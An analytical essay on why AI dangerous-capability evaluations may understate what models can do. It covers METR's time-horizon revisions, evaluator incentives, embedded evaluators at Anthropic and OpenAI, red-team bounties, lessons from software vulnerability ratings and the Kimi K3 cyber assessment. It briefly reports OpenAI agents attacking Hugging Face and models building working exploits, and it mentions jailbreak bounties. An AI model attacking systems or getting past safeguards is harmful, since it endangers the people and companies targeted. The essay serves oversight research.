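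METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that by late January METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, often because a task was confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks that would take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched to AISI's test software, but this had less effect. Changing the tasks alone raised o3's horizon from 94 to 116 minutes, and changing the software raised it to 119.

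GPT-5's 55% increase therefore shows how much an estimate can depend on which tasks the evaluators chose. It does not measure the elicitation gap, which requires both sides to face the same task. The new estimates mostly fell within the uncertainty ranges METR had published with the old ones. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because those ranges allow for an entirely new set of tasks, and METR had kept most of the old ones.

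The estimated horizons of stronger models tended to rise and those of weaker models to fall, which shortened the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others and some had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. We don't know how the estimates for the other 19 would have changed.

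### METR's downward correction

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had made recent models look more capable than they were. To estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, METR fits a curve to the model's results, in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The calculation had included a penalty on steep curves, which made all of them slightly too flat.

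The strongest models fail few of METR's tasks, so there is little data on where their success rate drops to half. The penalty made the curve too flat, which put that point at a longer task and so raised these models' 50% horizons. METR (2026) reports that removing the penalty lowered those horizons by up to 20%.

The correction had the opposite effect on the 80% horizon, which METR also publishes:

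80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Suppose that fitting with the penalty gives a 50% horizon of h = 10 hours and a slope of β = 0.5. The 80% horizon is then 10/16 of an hour, or about 38 minutes. If removing the penalty changes h to 8.5 hours and β to 0.6, the 80% horizon rises to about 51 minutes. The same correction makes the model look 15% less capable by the 50% horizon and about a third more capable by the 80% horizon, so anyone counting upward and downward revisions has to state which measure they use.

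METR then tried other reasonable ways of analysing its data, and most of them lowered recent models' 50% horizons further. Different curve shapes reduced them by up to 35%. For Claude Opus 4.6, leaving out the tasks METR had made public cut the estimate from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Allowing for errors in the human completion times might lower it by 25% to 40%. METR did not adopt these changes, and it stresses that its published uncertainty ranges include most of the resulting estimates.

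These results are good evidence that METR's early 2026 figures for the best models more likely overstated than understated performance under its own test conditions. The figures could still understate what the models can do with more effort. On AISI's hacking tasks, a larger token budget changed the best models' horizon far more than any of METR's statistical adjustments did.

### Claims too vague to recheck

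To remeasure a result, researchers need to know which model the first team used and how it ran the test. *Frontier Lag*, first published in May 2026, examined how often academic papers provide this information. According to its September revision, only 18.4% of papers with an available full text state when the model was tested. Among papers on models that can reason at length before answering, 21.2% say whether extended reasoning was on.

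Papers in leading journals may report the date of testing more often. The audit cites a review in which about half of 159 medical papers from highly ranked journals gave the date.

Many of the papers also tested models that were already out of date. Across 12,668 papers, the median paper's model scored 10.45 points below the best public model at the time on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities. That gap is about 1.3 times the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year. Yet the conclusions in 52.5% of the abstracts were about "AI" in general.

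The size of this lag is uncertain because the auditors had to estimate the testing date for most papers. Among the 746 papers that stated the date and tested a model on the index, the median lag was only 3.52 points. The lag may be smaller in this group because authors who report the date are also more careful about which model they test, or because the estimated dates for other papers are too late, which would make their models look more outdated than they were.

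A claim that "AI cannot do this" may stop being true when a better model appears, even though the older model's failure is still a correct result for that model. Nobody has to issue a correction when this happens. The audit did not rerun any tests, so it doesn't show how many conclusions would change with a newer model or better elicitation. It also covered applied fields such as medicine, law and coding, not dangerous capability evaluations in particular. Developers usually test their newest models for dangerous capabilities, so outdated models are probably less of a problem there than missing details about the test.

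### What nobody can count

By May 2026, METR's public log of changes to its estimates, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, had 17 entries. Most were for new models, and one was the March correction. The log did not list January's re-estimates, although the page showed the old and new results separately, so anyone who counted revisions from the log alone would have missed the larger set of changes.

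There seems to be no public register that covers AI evaluators in general. Without one, nobody knows how many findings anyone has rechecked, so the known reversals can't be converted into a rate. Suppose developers publish 50 findings that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and outsiders retest five of the models and overturn four of the findings. If nobody has checked the other 45, the share of wrong findings could be anywhere from 8% to 98%. The four reversals would attract attention, but they might reflect which models the outsiders chose more than how reliable the tests are. A developer may have issued no corrections because its tests are excellent or because it never rechecked its findings.

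## Who has an incentive to find more, and who to find less?

Rechecking a safety finding costs money, and the people best placed to do it often lose money if the result changes. They can get a result that suits them without lying, by ending the search early, and an outsider who sees only the result cannot tell that they did.

### Bounties, brokers and reputations in software

Many software companies pay outsiders a bounty for reporting a flaw, and they usually pay more for severe flaws. This gives researchers a financial incentive to rate a flaw higher and vendors an incentive to rate it lower. A researcher who has found a crash also has a reason to turn it into a working exploit. A large vendor probably worries much less about the bounty than about the emergency work and embarrassment that follow a critical rating. Bounties cannot explain Ivanti's mistake, because Ivanti found the flaw itself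 and had no bounty to pay.

Private buyers often pay more than vendors. In April 2024 Crowdfense, a broker that resells exploits to governments, offered $5 million to $7 million for a way to break into an iPhone and up to $3 million for a Chrome exploit. Apple doubled its highest bounty to $2 million in October 2025, and bonuses could take it above $5 million. Google's top reward for a single Chrome flaw in 2024 was $250,000. The two Chrome prices aren't directly comparable, because a broker usually wants a complete attack, which may need several flaws. All these prices may be out of date, since AI models can now build some browser exploits for about $1,000.

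A researcher who sells an exploit to a broker has to keep the flaw secret, because the exploit loses its value once the vendor fixes the flaw. High prices from private buyers therefore keep some of the best exploits out of the public record, and a vendor who rated such a flaw too low may never learn of the mistake.

Vendors can also have reasons to rate flaws too high. In the first half of 2009, Microsoft gave its top exploitability rating to 11 critical security bulletins, but exploits appeared within 30 days for only five of them. Microsoft said it had taken a "conservative approach" to protect customers, according to ITBusiness.ca. Andrew Storms, who had compared the index to a coin toss, thought this caution also protected Microsoft from people saying "I told you so" after an attack.

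Microsoft had less to gain from a rating that customers could compare across companies. John Pescatore of Gartner urged Microsoft to adopt CVSS, but expected the company to refuse because reporters could then point out that it had more high-rated flaws than Oracle or Adobe. Microsoft was publishing CVSS scores by 2022.

### Developers that test their own models

A developer that tests its own model pays for the elicitation and bears the cost of any delay. If the model later causes harm, other people bear most of that cost. In a hypothetical example, another $1 million of elicitation has a 5% chance of uncovering a dangerous capability. Dealing with it would delay the release, at a cost of $200 million, but prevent $2 billion of harm, of which the developer would have had to pay $100 million. The developer's expected gain from the extra testing is

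0.05 × ($100 million − $200 million) − $1 million = −$6 million

while the expected gain for everyone, including the developer, is

0.05 × ($2 billion − $200 million) − $1 million = $89 million

A developer that cared only about money would stop testing, unless it expected to pay more than $220 million of the harm.

Developers do sometimes accept the consequences, as OpenAI did when it delayed Astra. A striking result can also be good for business, because it advertises what the model can do. Sceptics suspected Anthropic of this motive when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. Developers are probably most tempted to stop testing early when a model scores just below a threshold that would trigger expensive safeguards.

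Outside evaluators lose no sales if a model's release is delayed, but they depend on the developer for access and time. In 2025, METR had little time to test OpenAI's o3 before its release. METR expected that "more elicitation effort" could have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

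More time to test the finished model may not be enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which evaluates models for deception and sabotage, has a stake in this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

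Evaluators' funding can create incentives too. METR accepts no money from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses a significant number of free tokens from the companies. It relies on donors, and its *Updates* reports new commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Donors who worry about AI may be more interested in alarming results. However, METR does publish results that make AI look less capable, such as its March correction, which lowered its main estimates for the strongest models.

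### A formal model of testing under competition

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, show mathematically how a lack of investment in tests could lead evaluators to underestimate danger. They assume that a model has a true level of danger, y, on a single scale, and that tests can miss danger but never report danger that isn't there. The evaluators' estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which any test detects danger, so it is a lower bound on y.

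The sensitivity r(u) describes how well the tests detect danger around level u. The estimate can be as low as x only if every test between x and y misses, and the probability of this is

P(ŷ ≤ x) = exp(−∫ₓʸ r(u) du)

If the sensitivity is k at every level, the estimate is on average about 1/k below the truth once y is well above zero. A good test with k = 2 underestimates by about half a level on average, and a weaker test with k = 0.5 by about two levels.

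Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the developer has promised to act at level 5. With the weaker tests, there is an 8% chance that nobody has detected that the model passed level 5 by the time it reaches level 10, compared with a chance close to zero with the better tests.

The result changes if nobody pays for tests of the most severe dangers. When sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, the chance of missing the crossing rises to 41% with the weaker tests and 9% with the better ones:

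exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)) ≈ 41%

exp(−(2 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)) ≈ 9%

If the threshold is well above the point where good testing ends, the chance of missing it can exceed 80% in both cases. Concentrating all the good tests at the top of the scale doesn't solve the problem, because evaluators then get little warning as the model approaches the threshold.

Bova and colleagues expect competition to produce this kind of drop in sensitivity. They cite earlier models of technology races, in which companies cut spending on safety to release first. They also describe motivated reasoning, in which a developer near a deadline dismisses a warning as a false alarm and spends its remaining effort justifying the dismissal, so better tests would not help.

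The model's numbers are illustrative, and it takes the effect of competition from other theoretical work, so it doesn't measure how much real developers underinvest. It also assumes there are no false alarms, so it cannot show whether competition might lead developers to exaggerate. Its most useful result is that evaluators can test thoroughly on average and still miss a threshold if the tests are weak near and above it.

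### When the company no longer pays the auditor

There is good experimental evidence from another industry that auditors' findings depend on who hires them and how. The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to have their pollution audited, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants.

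The researchers changed the system for about half of the plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other technicians to repeat a sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, when 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations.

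The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial cannot separate the effect of payment from the effects of random assignment and repeated measurements. AI evaluation also differs from emissions auditing because a technician can return to a chimney and measure its emissions, but nobody can directly measure the most that a model could do. Gujarat's auditors often had to report a false number to please a plant. An AI evaluator could please a developer by reporting a true score and not trying another scaffold, which would be harder to catch.

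### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its systems and staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, reports that the company has started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the team's reports but cannot veto the reports. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic supplied the six METR employees with equipment and workspace.

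Earlier reviewers had weaker rights. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe terms that allowed Anthropic to block their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Greater access led to much heavier redaction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The earlier reviewers had seen only an internal version of the Risk Report, so they probably had fewer secrets to reveal. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of an evaluator's independence.

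METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say when they depended on redacted evidence, but readers cannot check the reasoning. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to provide the missing information and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

Even so, access to private documents showed that Anthropic's public report in August had obscured how much the company thought AI had sped up its research. The public report acknowledged a considerable gain but described it as less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public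 wording was consistent with the central estimate, so an outsider who checked only whether it was literally true would have missed the problem.

METR had also criticised Anthropic before getting this access. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was low. One problem was a staff survey whose sample was too small and whose questions were too coarse to provide much evidence.

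Critics still doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, that METR has too few employees, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR's critical reviews are evidence that friendship doesn't determine its findings. But they don't answer the last objection, because Anthropic controls the access METR needs for its next review.

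Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, so it may have more to lose than METR from findings that discourage adoption. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

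### OpenAI's four assessors

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and can publish its findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication. The table compares METR's work at Anthropic with three of OpenAI's agreements.

| Evaluator | What the company provides | Limits on publication | Who decides the scope |
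| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Access, equipment and workspace, but no funding | Anthropic may require narrow redactions | Anthropic grants the access |
| METR at OpenAI | Access, but no funding | OpenAI may redact confidential information | The two agree on a training run, and METR sets priorities within it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Computing, equipment and workspace, but no payment | The same, and no results on internal-only models | The two agree on it, and OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
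| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Access, tools and computing | The same, with limits on using conversations with staff | The two agree on four questions |

The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers and compares it to contract work. Such work may make the models safer, but it is less useful as an independent check.

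Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains the restrictions on its six-week project. OpenAI has to approve the staff, though Transluce can report which access requests OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings, including those on internal-only models. The public will not see the results for internal-only models, even though outside testers rarely get to study them.

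Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) emphasises Apollo's right to explain its working conditions in public. OpenAI cannot redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

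OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that standards for this work do not exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Access to employees matters because they can tell outsiders about problems they would not know to look for.

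These projects are also unlikely to reveal much about misuse by determined actors. They focus on whether models behave as their developers intend and whether monitoring would catch those that don't. None of the agreements focuses on how much a well-funded attacker could get out of a model, so a larger elicitation gap could go unnoticed even if all four projects are done well.

More companies may soon have outside auditors. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents its four agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord. If each company chooses and pays its auditor and negotiates the scope and redactions, the arrangement will have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's old system.

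### Paying a red team to persist

Developers who want to know what a determined actor could do have to pay a red team to keep trying after its first attempts fail. A team on a flat fee earns the same whatever it finds, so it has no financial reason to exaggerate, but it also has little reason to continue once the paid hours run out. A team that hopes the developer will hire it again may also prefer not to find too much.

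A bounty pays only for success, so its size determines how long people will keep trying. Suppose a researcher gives up $4,000 of other income for each week of work, and there is a 50% chance that the model has a certain dangerous capability. If it does, each week has a 20% chance of revealing it. The chance of success is 10% in the first week, and it falls after each failure because the failure is evidence that the model lacks the capability.

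With a $50,000 bounty, the work is worthwhile only while the weekly chance is above 8%, so the researcher should give up after two weeks. With $500,000, the limit is 0.8%, and it makes sense to continue for 15 weeks. If the capability exists, the larger bounty raises the chance of finding it from 36% to 96%:

1 − 0.8² = 36%

1 − 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 96%

A criminal who expected to make $500,000 from the capability would have the same reason to persist for 15 weeks. If a developer offered a $50,000 bounty and nobody claimed it, that would therefore be little evidence that such a criminal would fail. Researchers may also give up sooner if they expect a rival to claim the bounty first.

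Bounties also attract worthless claims. The developers of curl stopped paying bounties in early 2026 after receiving many poor reports written with AI. A bounty also has to reward people for showing that a model can do more than its developer thought. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that would make a model answer all ten of its test questions on biology and chemistry, but that rewards people for getting past safeguards.

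A prize for beating a published result would target the elicitation gap more directly. The developer would publish a model's score, the budget and the test conditions, then pay anyone who got a higher score from the same model, with more money for larger improvements. Glazunov and Brand made this kind of improvement when they raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on Meta's hacking tests. Entrants would need a version of the model without refusals, so the developer would have to vet entrants if the tasks were dangerous. Someone other than the developer should choose the tasks, because the developer could protect its result by choosing a test on which the model already scores close to the maximum. A bounty for difficult new test tasks, like the one METR offered in 2023, could help with this problem.

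The Gujarat trial suggests another option. A central fund could pay red teams a flat fee and assign them to developers at random. For a sample of models, a second team with the same budget would repeat the work, and the first team would lose part of a bonus if the second elicited much more from the model. Because the budgets are equal, the first team would be penalized only for missing what it could have found with its own budget. To estimate how much more a richer actor could elicit, the fund could also offer a large prize to anyone who beat both teams with a bigger budget. No trial seems to have compared these forms of pay for AI red teams, but I expect this combination to reward persistence better than a flat fee alone.

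## How far does the software record carry over to AI models?

Even a well-paid red team can miss a capability that a model has. Software experts have made the same kind of mistake about flaws, which suggests that AI evaluators make it too. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. When experts rate a flaw "not exploitable", they have made a limited search for an exploit and failed to find one.
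2. When evaluators conclude that a model lacks a capability, they have made a limited search for it and failed to find it.
3. In software, more determined searchers have sometimes succeeded where the first ones failed.
4. Searches of the same kind tend to fail in the same way.

Therefore, some findings that a model lacks a capability are probably wrong.

### Do the premises hold?

Software experts often search less for a working exploit than people making this argument assume. No public account shows that Ivanti or F5 seriously tried to build one before giving a low rating. AI evaluators, by contrast, usually run the model on the task many times. A model's failure in testing is better evidence than an untested opinion, so the software record may make evaluators seem wrong more often than they are.

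Suciu and colleagues explain that to prove a flaw unexploitable, an analyst has to reason about all the states an attacker could force the program into, including ones its developers never planned for. AI evaluators face a similar difficulty because they cannot list every prompt, tool and training method that might improve a model's performance. Software analysts can still sometimes get a proof, for instance if no attacker can reach the faulty code, but nobody has a comparable proof for a large AI model.

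Evaluators also don't always claim that a capability is missing. OpenAI, for example, announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. The argument doesn't apply to findings like this, which leave the question open.

Attackers have clearly overturned some low ratings, but the best-known cases are famous because the rating failed. They support only a weak conclusion. Suppose developers publish 50 findings that a model lacks a capability, and each independently has a 2% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is

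1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

so "some are probably wrong" can be true even when almost all of them are right. The argument doesn't identify the wrong ones either.

AI research already supports the conclusion that evaluations may underestimate what models can do, because researchers have obtained higher scores from models that others had tested poorly. The software record adds evidence that experts still make such mistakes after decades of practice, even with outsiders checking their work.

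### Single flaws and degrees of capability

A software flaw stays the same until someone changes the code, and a working exploit proves that attackers can exploit it. An AI model's capability is harder to pin down because it is a matter of degree. A model might complete 30% of one set of hacking tasks and 5% of a harder set, and its developer has to set the threshold at which that ability counts as dangerous. Evaluators can therefore underestimate a model badly and still make the right decision, as long as its true ability is also below the threshold.

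Evaluators can also treat partial success as a warning that a model is getting close to a working exploit. ExploitBench, the public test on which Astra scored 100%, divides exploit development into 16 abilities. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how a program checks each one, so evaluators can see how far a model got even if it never ran its own code on the target.

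Warning time can be short when a task has many steps, because improvements on each step compound. If an attack has ten steps and a model completes each one 80% of the time, it completes the whole attack about 11% of the time. If a better scaffold raises the rate for each step to 95%, the model completes the attack about 60% of the time. An evaluation that modestly underestimates the success rate on each step can therefore greatly underestimate how often the whole attack would succeed.

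### Retraining

Evaluators can fine-tune a model to see what it could do after an attacker had trained it. An attacker with the weights could build and use such a model. Software analysts have no close equivalent. They can practise on an easier program, as Project Zero did before it exploited the glibc flaw, but success there doesn't prove that the real program is exploitable.

This makes a negative finding about a model more trustworthy than a low rating for a flaw, but only if the evaluators did the fine-tuning, which they often don't. AISI acknowledges in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it made no special effort to improve the performance of the open-weight models it tested and probably underestimated them slightly.

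### Patches and published weights

A software vendor can patch a flaw, so a wrong rating matters less as customers install the fix. The developer of a closed model can act faster by restricting or withdrawing the model for everyone at once, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall them.

This difference makes a mistake in testing an open-weight model more serious, though it doesn't make the tests less accurate when they are run. Outsiders also have unlimited time to find a method that the evaluators missed.

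A developer can still make the next version less dangerous. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It still outperformed its predecessor, and the change did not affect models whose weights Moonshot had already published. Attackers may also be able to restore the removed capabilities. In October, AISI found that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective, but that its effects might not survive fine-tuning.

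### Is there a public list of AI misuse?

Researchers can check software ratings against the KEV catalog of exploited flaws. No public list seems to do this for AI misuse, though the AI Incident Database and the AI Vulnerability Database come closest. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a standard report that would describe the system, how to reproduce the flaw and how often it appears. To check an evaluation against such reports, researchers would also need to know what the evaluators concluded about the model involved, and how much of the work a skilled person did.

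Many AI companies also make problems hard to report. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods found that 36% of the 264 companies they studied that sell AI products had no established channel for disclosing vulnerabilities.

The public therefore depends heavily on companies that investigate attacks. In May 2026, Google described criminals who had used AI to write an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) calls it the first confirmed case of its kind. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but their mistakes probably interfered with that plan.

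Someone who used a model to plan an attack and left no trace of doing so would not appear in any such account. Without a list like KEV, the small number of known failures is weak evidence that AI evaluations are accurate.

### Do experts mostly overrate danger?

A sceptic could argue that if AI evaluators resemble software experts, they may overrate danger more often than they underrate it. Systems that score software vulnerabilities mostly raise false alarms, since even Microsoft's top ratings were followed by a known exploit less than half the time.

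Early data on flaws found with AI seem to support the sceptic. The security company VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, adds that Anthropic's programme for securing software with Claude Mythos Preview had reported more than 23,000 findings. Only 126 had become published CVEs, and attackers were known to have exploited one.

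These figures will probably rise, because the exploited flaws on VulnCheck's list took a median of 80 days after publication to be added. Google's data are also less reassuring. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that exploitation grew by almost 100%, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation. VulnCheck, however, found that the number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication held steady at about 200 in the first half of 2026.

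False alarms don't refute the argument, because experts can overrate many flaws and still underrate others. People who answer the sceptic usually add that a missed danger can do far more harm than a false alarm. Suppose that publishing a model's weights would bring $1 billion of benefits, but there is a 2% chance that evaluators missed a capability that would cause $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, so the developer should keep the weights private even though the evaluators are 98% likely to be right.

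This reply shows how a developer should act given the probability of a miss, but doesn't establish that probability. If the chance of a miss were 0.1%, the expected harm would be $100 million and publishing would be the better choice. Publishing also has real benefits, since organisations can adapt an open-weight model and run it without sending their data to anyone. Someone can fully accept the reply and still believe that evaluators overestimate danger on average.

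### When models build the exploits

People who rate software vulnerabilities have assumed that a person would have to build the exploit. Microsoft rates exploitation "less likely" when attackers would probably find the code difficult to write, for example because it takes expertise or precise timing. AI models have made that work much easier.

In the Windows tests by Xiao and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview crashed the system through 18 of the 21 flaws within six hours. It then built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control, for an average of about $2,000 each. In 2020, by comparison, the security company Mandiant studied 25 flaws with published patches and found that 16 took a month or more to exploit.

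Microsoft's ratings did not predict which flaws the model could trigger. The model triggered five of the seven higher-rated flaws, a smaller share than it triggered of the low-rated ones. The sample is too small to show that the low-rated flaws were easier, but the results suggest that the expertise needed to reach a flaw is no longer much of an obstacle.

Experts have also misjudged which methods are practical. Seunghyun Lee, one of ExploitBench's creators, and the developer of an earlier exploit had discussed a plan for exploiting a V8 flaw but quickly dismissed it as too complex. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview carried out the same plan without any public description of the technique. Its exploits worked almost every time, while the earlier ones worked only some of the time. Lee already knew that the flaw was exploitable but misjudged how well it could be exploited.

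Other models have improved as well. TechInformed reports that when the security company Forescout repeated its tests in 2026, half of the models built working exploits without complex prompts. A year earlier, 93% had failed.

Xiao and colleagues point out that attackers still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Their Windows tests also covered only flaws that require an attacker to already have an account on the machine.

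Since exploits now cost less, a low rating from 2020 may be wrong today even if it was right about human attackers. Past error rates are therefore a poor guide to how many current ratings attackers will prove wrong. Findings about AI models can go out of date in the same way, because an attacker can use a newer model to build a better scaffold for an older one.

The people who rate flaws can use AI models too. Xiao and colleagues spent roughly $850 on each Windows flaw, counting the failures. At that price, Microsoft could test the 700 or so flaws it probably rated "less likely" in the first half of 2026 for about $600,000. Other kinds of flaw might cost more to test, and a failed attempt would still prove nothing, but a low rating would at least follow a real attempt to build an exploit.

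### The assessment of Kimi K3

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. They published the results on 23 July, a week after the model's release and a few days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. On ExploitBench, the model had to exploit 41 known flaws in V8. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, it had up to 100 million tokens to complete a 32-step attack.

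| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model | Best US models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Flaws used to run the attacker's code | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | – | Up to 7 of 10 |

The US models' average score comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), and the other results come from NIST.

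The testers' main conclusion was that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the best US models. More effort would overturn this comparison only if it helped Kimi K3 much more than it helped those models. A claim that Kimi K3 cannot run an attacker's code through these flaws would be much easier to overturn, because a single success would disprove it.

Zero successes in 41 tasks is still useful evidence. If Kimi K3 had a 7% chance of succeeding on each flaw, independently of the others, it would have failed on all of them only about 5% of the time:

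0.93⁴¹ ≈ 0.05

The calculation applies only to the methods the testers used. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and the published assessment does not mention fine-tuning. Moonshot has since released the weights, TechInformed reports, so anyone with enough computing power can now try fine-tuning the model. They would not need to remove the safeguards first, because the safeguards did not stop the model from attempting attacks in the tests.

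The results on The Last Ones show how an average can understate the risk. Kimi K3 typically got about halfway, but one of its ten runs completed the attack, and a criminal can keep the best run and ignore the others. If the true success rate is 10%, ten more runs would produce at least one complete attack about 65% of the time. Ten runs are too few to establish that rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The cyber range also has no defenders who might notice the failed runs.

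Claude Mythos Preview had first completed the range only three months earlier. Unlike that model, Kimi K3 would soon be available for anyone to download.

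## How can evaluators allow for what they have not elicited?

Evaluators often publish their results before other people have finished working on a model, as happened with Kimi K3. They can allow for what others may find, describe their tests so that readers can judge the result, or get more people to try to elicit dangerous capabilities.

### Safety margins

A safety margin sets the score that triggers action below the score considered dangerous. If a model would be dangerous at a score of 50%, its developer might act at 40%. METR recommended a margin in 2024 because the developer may improve the model before the next test, and because outsiders may elicit more capability from it, particularly if they steal the weights.

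Evaluators can estimate part of the margin by testing at several budgets. Suppose that a model scores 11% on a set of hacking tasks with a budget of $100, 22% with $1,000 and 30% with $10,000. The best-fitting straight line, with the budget on a logarithmic scale, is

score = 21 + 9.5 × (log₁₀ budget − 3)

Each tenfold increase in budget adds 9.5 points, so an actor with $100,000 should reach 40%. If the danger level is 50%, the alarm level for a $10,000 test should be 9.5 points lower, at about 40%, and this model is below that. But the estimate depends on the trend continuing beyond the tested range.

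| Beyond $10,000 | Score with $100,000 |
| --- | --- |
| The curve goes flat | About 30% |
| The curve rises half as fast | About 35% |
| The trend continues | 40% |
| The trend continues and a new method adds 20 points | 60% |

A gain of 20 points is realistic, since better scaffolds have added more than that on some hacking tests. To allow for it as well, the evaluators would have to set the alarm at about 20%, and this model would already have set it off. The decision therefore depends more on how much a method not yet invented would add than on the slope, which the evaluators can measure.

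The line is also less certain than its close fit suggests. With only three points, the standard 95% prediction interval for the score at $100,000 runs from 12% to 68%. Testing at more budgets would narrow the interval, but it wouldn't reveal a method the evaluators don't know about.

*We need a science of evals*, an essay from Apollo Research, contrasts AI evaluation with ordinary product testing, such as bending shoes repeatedly to see how the material wears. Engineers can choose a sensible margin because they know roughly how a material behaves beyond the tested load. AI evaluators have little comparable knowledge. For GPT-4, a margin based on METR's improvements would have been 8 points, while one based on OpenAI's further training would have been 26.

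OpenAI leaves a safety margin but does not quantify it. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules, the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. With Astra, this caution gave OpenAI more than three weeks to tighten its controls before it confirmed the Critical rating.

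This rule works badly once the tests are too easy for the models. A perfect score on an easy test cannot rule out a dangerous capability, so every new model, including harmless ones, would count as having crossed the threshold.

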